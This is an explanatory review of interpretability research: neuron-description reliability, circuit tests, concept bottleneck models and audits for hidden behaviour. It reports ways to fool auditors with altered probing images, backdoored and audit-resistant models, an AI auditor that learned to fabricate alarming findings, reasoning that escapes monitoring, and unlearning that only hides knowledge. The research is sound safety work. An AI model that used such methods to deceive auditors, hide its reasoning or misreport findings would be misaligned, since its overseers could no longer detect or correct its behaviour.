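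The team uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, to measure how stable a description is. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing images, allowing repeats, and run the description method on it. They do this 100 times, count how often each concept comes up, and collect the most frequent concepts until these account for at least 95 of the runs. The neuron gets this set of candidates instead of a single name. In their examples from an image classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect's names were more varied and included odd ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

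The paper also proves a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin. This assumption is doubtful when the list consists of common English words, many of which are near-synonyms, or when the neuron responds equally to two things. The bootstrap also can't reveal a flaw that is present throughout the dataset. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to one hospital's markings. If cloudy lungs and those markings always appear together in the probing images, they will also appear together in every resample.

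The lab had already shown how much neuron descriptions depend on the probing data. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) altered only the probing images, not the network. Random noise too faint to see changed 28 per cent of MILAN's descriptions of neurons in a late layer. MILAN writes a phrase about the images that most activate a neuron. The same noise changed about 6 per cent of Network Dissection's descriptions.

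Deliberate changes affected the labels far more. The team changed pixels by at most 4 parts in 255 so that a neuron activated less on its usual concept and more on another. Altering fewer than 10 per cent of the images changed Network Dissection's label for more than 80 per cent of neurons in the higher layers. One neuron's label changed from "bus" to "bed". A developer with a biased model could use this method to mislead an auditor who relies on the developer's images. Auditors could defend against this by using their own images, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that auditors can't collect a dataset for every task. The experiments didn't include CLIP-Dissect or OpenAI's pipeline.

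Even without tampering, a neuron's description can change with the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another.

### Testing what a neuron or circuit does

Like NeuronEval, the lab's guarantees and crowdsourced study cover only which inputs activate a neuron, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the concept. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the network, as Huang's team did. Claims about circuits rest mainly on such interventions.

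Barez and colleagues describe two basic tests, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. The necessity score is the share of the model's performance that is lost without the circuit, and the sufficiency score is the share that the circuit achieves alone. Arora's completeness and faithfulness scores are versions of these tests.

More demanding tests check what the parts of a circuit represent. In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces a part's activations with those from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a neuron represents only which state a city is in, the model should still answer "Austin" to a question about Dallas when the neuron's activation is taken from a question about Houston. An interchange intervention, the kind of swap Huang's team used, takes the activation from an input that should change the answer. If the activation comes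 from a question about Oakland, the model should answer "Sacramento".

These tests can also mislead. Suppose a model has two separate pathways that can each produce the right answer. Removing one doesn't change the answer, so its necessity score is 0, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part, even though testing it alone would give a sufficiency score of 1. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. The rest may include the unusual cases a safety auditor cares about most.

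Some circuits come from a replacement model, a more readable copy that only approximates the original. A circuit can accurately describe the copy and still miss part of what the original does, so researchers have to repeat the interventions on the original.

Other problems come from how researchers choose and report their tests. Many papers present examples where a method works well, but omit the failures and the share of cases covered. Many also lack a simple baseline, such as removing the same number of random components. Huang's results show why a baseline matters. Swapping more neurons had more effect on every task, however the team chose them. Without the random groups, the effect of swapping larger groups could have been mistaken for evidence that OpenAI's descriptions were right.

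## Concept bottlenecks, and what each approach offers for auditing and alignment

Researchers write neuron descriptions after a network is trained, and the network may not use the concepts they describe. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), developers choose the concepts first, then build a network that has to compute its output from them.

### How a concept bottleneck model computes its output

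Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the computation as two steps:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Here φ gives the input x a score on each concept, and ψ computes the output y from those scores. Usually ψ is a weighted sum, so anyone can read off how much each concept contributed. Suppose a classifier scores a photo 0.9 for "floppy ears", 0.2 for "long whiskers" and 0.8 for "collar", and combines the scores like this:

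dog = 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.0

cat = −1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1

The answer is "dog". If the photo really shows a cat and the "floppy ears" score is wrong, a user can set that score to 0 without having to search for a circuit. The totals become 0.2 for dog and 0.8 for cat, so the answer changes to "cat". But the explanation covers only the last step. How φ computes the "floppy ears" score from pixels is as opaque as in any other network.

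The original concept bottleneck model, from 2020, needed a label for every concept on every training example, which is expensive. Weng's lab removed that requirement in 2023 with Label-free CBM. GPT-3 generates concepts from the class names, and CLIP scores how well each concept fits each training image, much as in CLIP-Dissect. The developer trains a new layer to turn an existing image network's activations into concept scores, then trains a final layer to turn those scores into a class. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that Label-free CBM reached 71.95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, and 74.31 per cent on a dataset of 200 bird species.

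### When the names don't explain the decision

All of this assumes that each concept score measures only the concept it is named after. The scores often carry other information too, which researchers call leakage. The explanation can then be misleading even though the arithmetic is correct.

Tapli and colleagues took a CBM like the lab's and replaced its concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" in one run and with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law in another. Both versions still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes.

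Suppose, for example, that the image network outputs two numbers, a for how dog-like a picture is and b for how cat-like. The concept layer computes a + b, labelled "fifth", and a − b, labelled "record". Adding the two gives 2a, so the final layer can still recognise dogs, but its explanation would be that the picture scores high on "fifth" and "record".

More generally, let f(x) be the image network's activations, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f those of the final layer. The output is

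W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x)

and the right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier, in which the concepts have disappeared. Label-free CBM has this structure.

Weng's lab had already studied leakage when it presented VLG-CBM at NeurIPS in 2024. Bruch explains in *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand* that a language model proposes the concepts and an object detector checks that they are visible in the training images. The lab also introduced a limit on the number of effective concepts (NEC), which measures how many concepts a model relies on for its predictions. In the example above, a model that could use only one concept would have to choose between a + b and a − b, and neither is a good test for dogs. The lab then compared the accuracy of CBMs at the same NEC. Across five datasets, VLG-CBM beat earlier models by up to 51 per cent.

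The NEC limit addresses part of the problem well. The lab had proved that the expected error from using random concepts falls to zero as their number approaches the number of activations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that far fewer can be enough. For example, if the activations vary along only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts let the final layer reconstruct them exactly, under some simplifying assumptions. However, this reconstruction combines all the concepts at once, which a strict NEC limit would largely prevent.

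Their other objection, that CLIP and object detectors make consistent mistakes, is harder to answer. These mistakes don't cancel out during training the way random ones tend to. If the labelling model labels every sky "clouds", the "clouds" neuron will learn to respond to clear skies. Using fewer concepts doesn't help, because the model still uses the misnamed neuron. Schmalwasser and colleagues include both Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM in their tests, and argue that researchers should measure concept accuracy separately from the accuracy of the final answer.

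Tapli and colleagues propose a different repair. They put a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two layers can't merge into one. With sensible concepts, their model scored 85.47 per cent on ImageNet100, compared with 91.30 per cent for a classifier without a bottleneck. With random words as concepts, accuracy fell by roughly 25 points to about 60 per cent. Guessing would give 1 per cent, so a good deal of information still seems to get through meaningless concepts. The team accepts that its models need further testing for leakage.

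### The lab's concept bottleneck language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to text. Its system, CB-LLM, has one version that classifies text and another that generates it.

The classifier is built much like Label-free CBM. ChatGPT proposes concepts, a semantic similarity model scores each training text on them, and the final layer uses a sparse weighted sum. A correction step also removes negative scores and makes the concept labels agree with the text's class. With this step, CB-LLM often came close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy, and exceeded it on some datasets. But because the correction uses the right answer to adjust the concept labels, it could teach a concept neuron to follow the class rather than the text. Crowdworkers rated CB-LLM's neurons as matching their concepts reasonably well, which is some evidence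 against this.

The team demonstrates a correction on a Yelp review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. CB-LLM classified the review as negative. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the concept "Overpriced", which requires only switching off one neuron or deleting its weights in the final layer. "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" then became the dominant concepts, and the classification changed to positive. The researchers suggest that a developer might want this because people in different places disagree about what counts as expensive.

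Writing text is harder, since no short list of concepts holds enough information to choose the next word. CB-LLM therefore adds a second, unsupervised layer beside the concept layer, whose neurons have no assigned meanings. Concept information could leak into this second layer, allowing the model to choose words using only the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, the researchers use adversarial training, in which one part of the training tries to recover the concepts from the unsupervised layer while another adjusts the layer to stop them from being recovered.

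To test steering, the researchers set a concept neuron to a chosen value and had a separate classifier judge whether the resulting text expressed the concept. Steering succeeded significantly more often with adversarial training than without it. CB-LLM also detected concepts almost as accurately as a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to detect them, and its text was about as fluent as that of a fine-tuned Llama. In a demonstration chatbot, two neurons detected harmful and benign prompts, and two others controlled whether the reply was benign or toxic. Users can set the second pair to make the chatbot safer, but they can also easily misuse it to produce toxic replies.

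### Failures that nobody listed in advance

Adversarial training removes only the listed concepts from the unsupervised layer. Suppose the chatbot had learned to recommend one company's products whenever a user mentioned money. None of its four neurons represents that behaviour, so it could run entirely through the unsupervised layer. This seriously limits the method's use for alignment, because the most worrying failures may be ones that no developer thought to list.

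SAEs have roughly the opposite problem. They discover features without a list of concepts, but they may miss the concepts a user cares about. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a CVPR 2026 paper, Weng's lab and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined the two approaches in a concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE). They start with a trained SAE and score each feature on how interpretable it is and how well it steers the model. They discard the features that score poorly and add new ones for user-chosen concepts that the remaining features don't cover. They train the added part to match its concepts, restore the information lost with the discarded features, and improve steering.

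The combined system did better than ordinary SAEs on the team's measures of interpretability and steering, both in models that process images and text and in image generators. Steering failed more often with the features the team discarded than with those it kept. Discarding features is risky for an auditor, however, because a feature that is hard to name and does little on ordinary images might be the only sign of a rare failure. It would be sensible to keep the original SAE as well.

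Another response is to make the list of concepts enormous. The start-up Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues describe. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The concept module sits just before the model chooses its words. It splits the activations h at that point into known concepts, an unknown part and a residual, so the score of each candidate word y is an exact sum:

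score(y) = known · W_y + unknown · W_y + residual · W_y

where W_y is the model's list of weights for that word. An auditor can see how much of the score came from named concepts and how much didn't.

Guide Labs trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the penalty for adding concepts stayed fixed as the models grew. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and based more of each decision on them. The concept module makes up 4 per cent of the model at 8 billion parameters, and the team projects less than 1 per cent for the largest models. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

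This is the best evidence so far that built-in concepts needn't ruin a language model. But 8 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and the claims about frontier models are extrapolations. The exact sum also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed each concept score, so an auditor who wanted to know why a concept was active would still need something like circuit analysis.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

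Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards practical tasks of this kind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting away from ambitious reverse engineering. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was now concentrating on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

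Neurons have an advantage over concept bottlenecks in this search because nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used open models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and in some cases the model's weights were enough. Descriptions of the original neurons remained useful because fine-tuning had largely reused the neurons' existing functions. An auditor without access to the original model couldn't make this comparison.

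A different tool produced one of the clearest results on a planted behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into a paragraph of text and another to turn the paragraph back into an activation. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the intermediate step is prose instead of a list of feature activations. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The team then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents using baseline methods, and could do so without seeing the training data that had produced the misalignment.

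They also used it on Claude Opus 4.6, which they had not sabotaged. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

The paragraphs sometimes contain false details. For example, the tool might name a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentions. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including steering, inspection of the training data, and attribution graphs, which are a form of circuit analysis. Testing a specific suspicion seems a sensible role for circuit analysis in an audit, since it is too laborious for a broad search.

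Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to a model that is harder to investigate. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a benchmark on which current auditing systems, which question a model from the outside, largely failed against models trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang also found that an AI auditor trained with badly designed rewards learned to fabricate alarming findings. To keep false alarms rare, they had to include harmless models in the training. An auditor with access to neurons or written explanations would need the same check, since a large model will always contain something that looks suspicious.

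### Monitoring and correcting a known behaviour

Fixed concepts are much less limiting once a developer knows what to look for. CB-LLM's chatbot has a neuron that marks harmful requests token by token, and a developer could set an alert for when it activates. Something similar is possible in a model without a bottleneck, where Shone and Dunlap chose existing neurons by their descriptions and their effects on the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when a problem is new and nobody has collected examples yet.

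Demand for such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Correcting a behaviour is harder than detecting it. Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's output to a model's activations steered the model about as well as trained steering methods did, but those methods are fairly weak. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering two small Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking the model in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs and steering vectors did worse than both. Internal steering could still be useful when a model ignores its instructions, because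 prompting doesn't solve that problem.

Steering also fails in less predictable ways. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 deliberately altered models of up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations along a direction meant to detect such backdoors worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

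In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These results show that testing a steering vector at one strength, or on its own, isn't enough to predict its effect at other strengths or in combination with other vectors. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, the results don't show how often the problem arises naturally.

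Even a correction that passes the usual tests may be superficial. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. The "Overpriced" edit may be superficial too. Switching off that neuron blocks one route from price to rating, but a complaint about price could still lower the rating through another concept, such as "poor value". To find out, the developer would have to run the edited model on pairs of reviews that differ only in what they say about the price.
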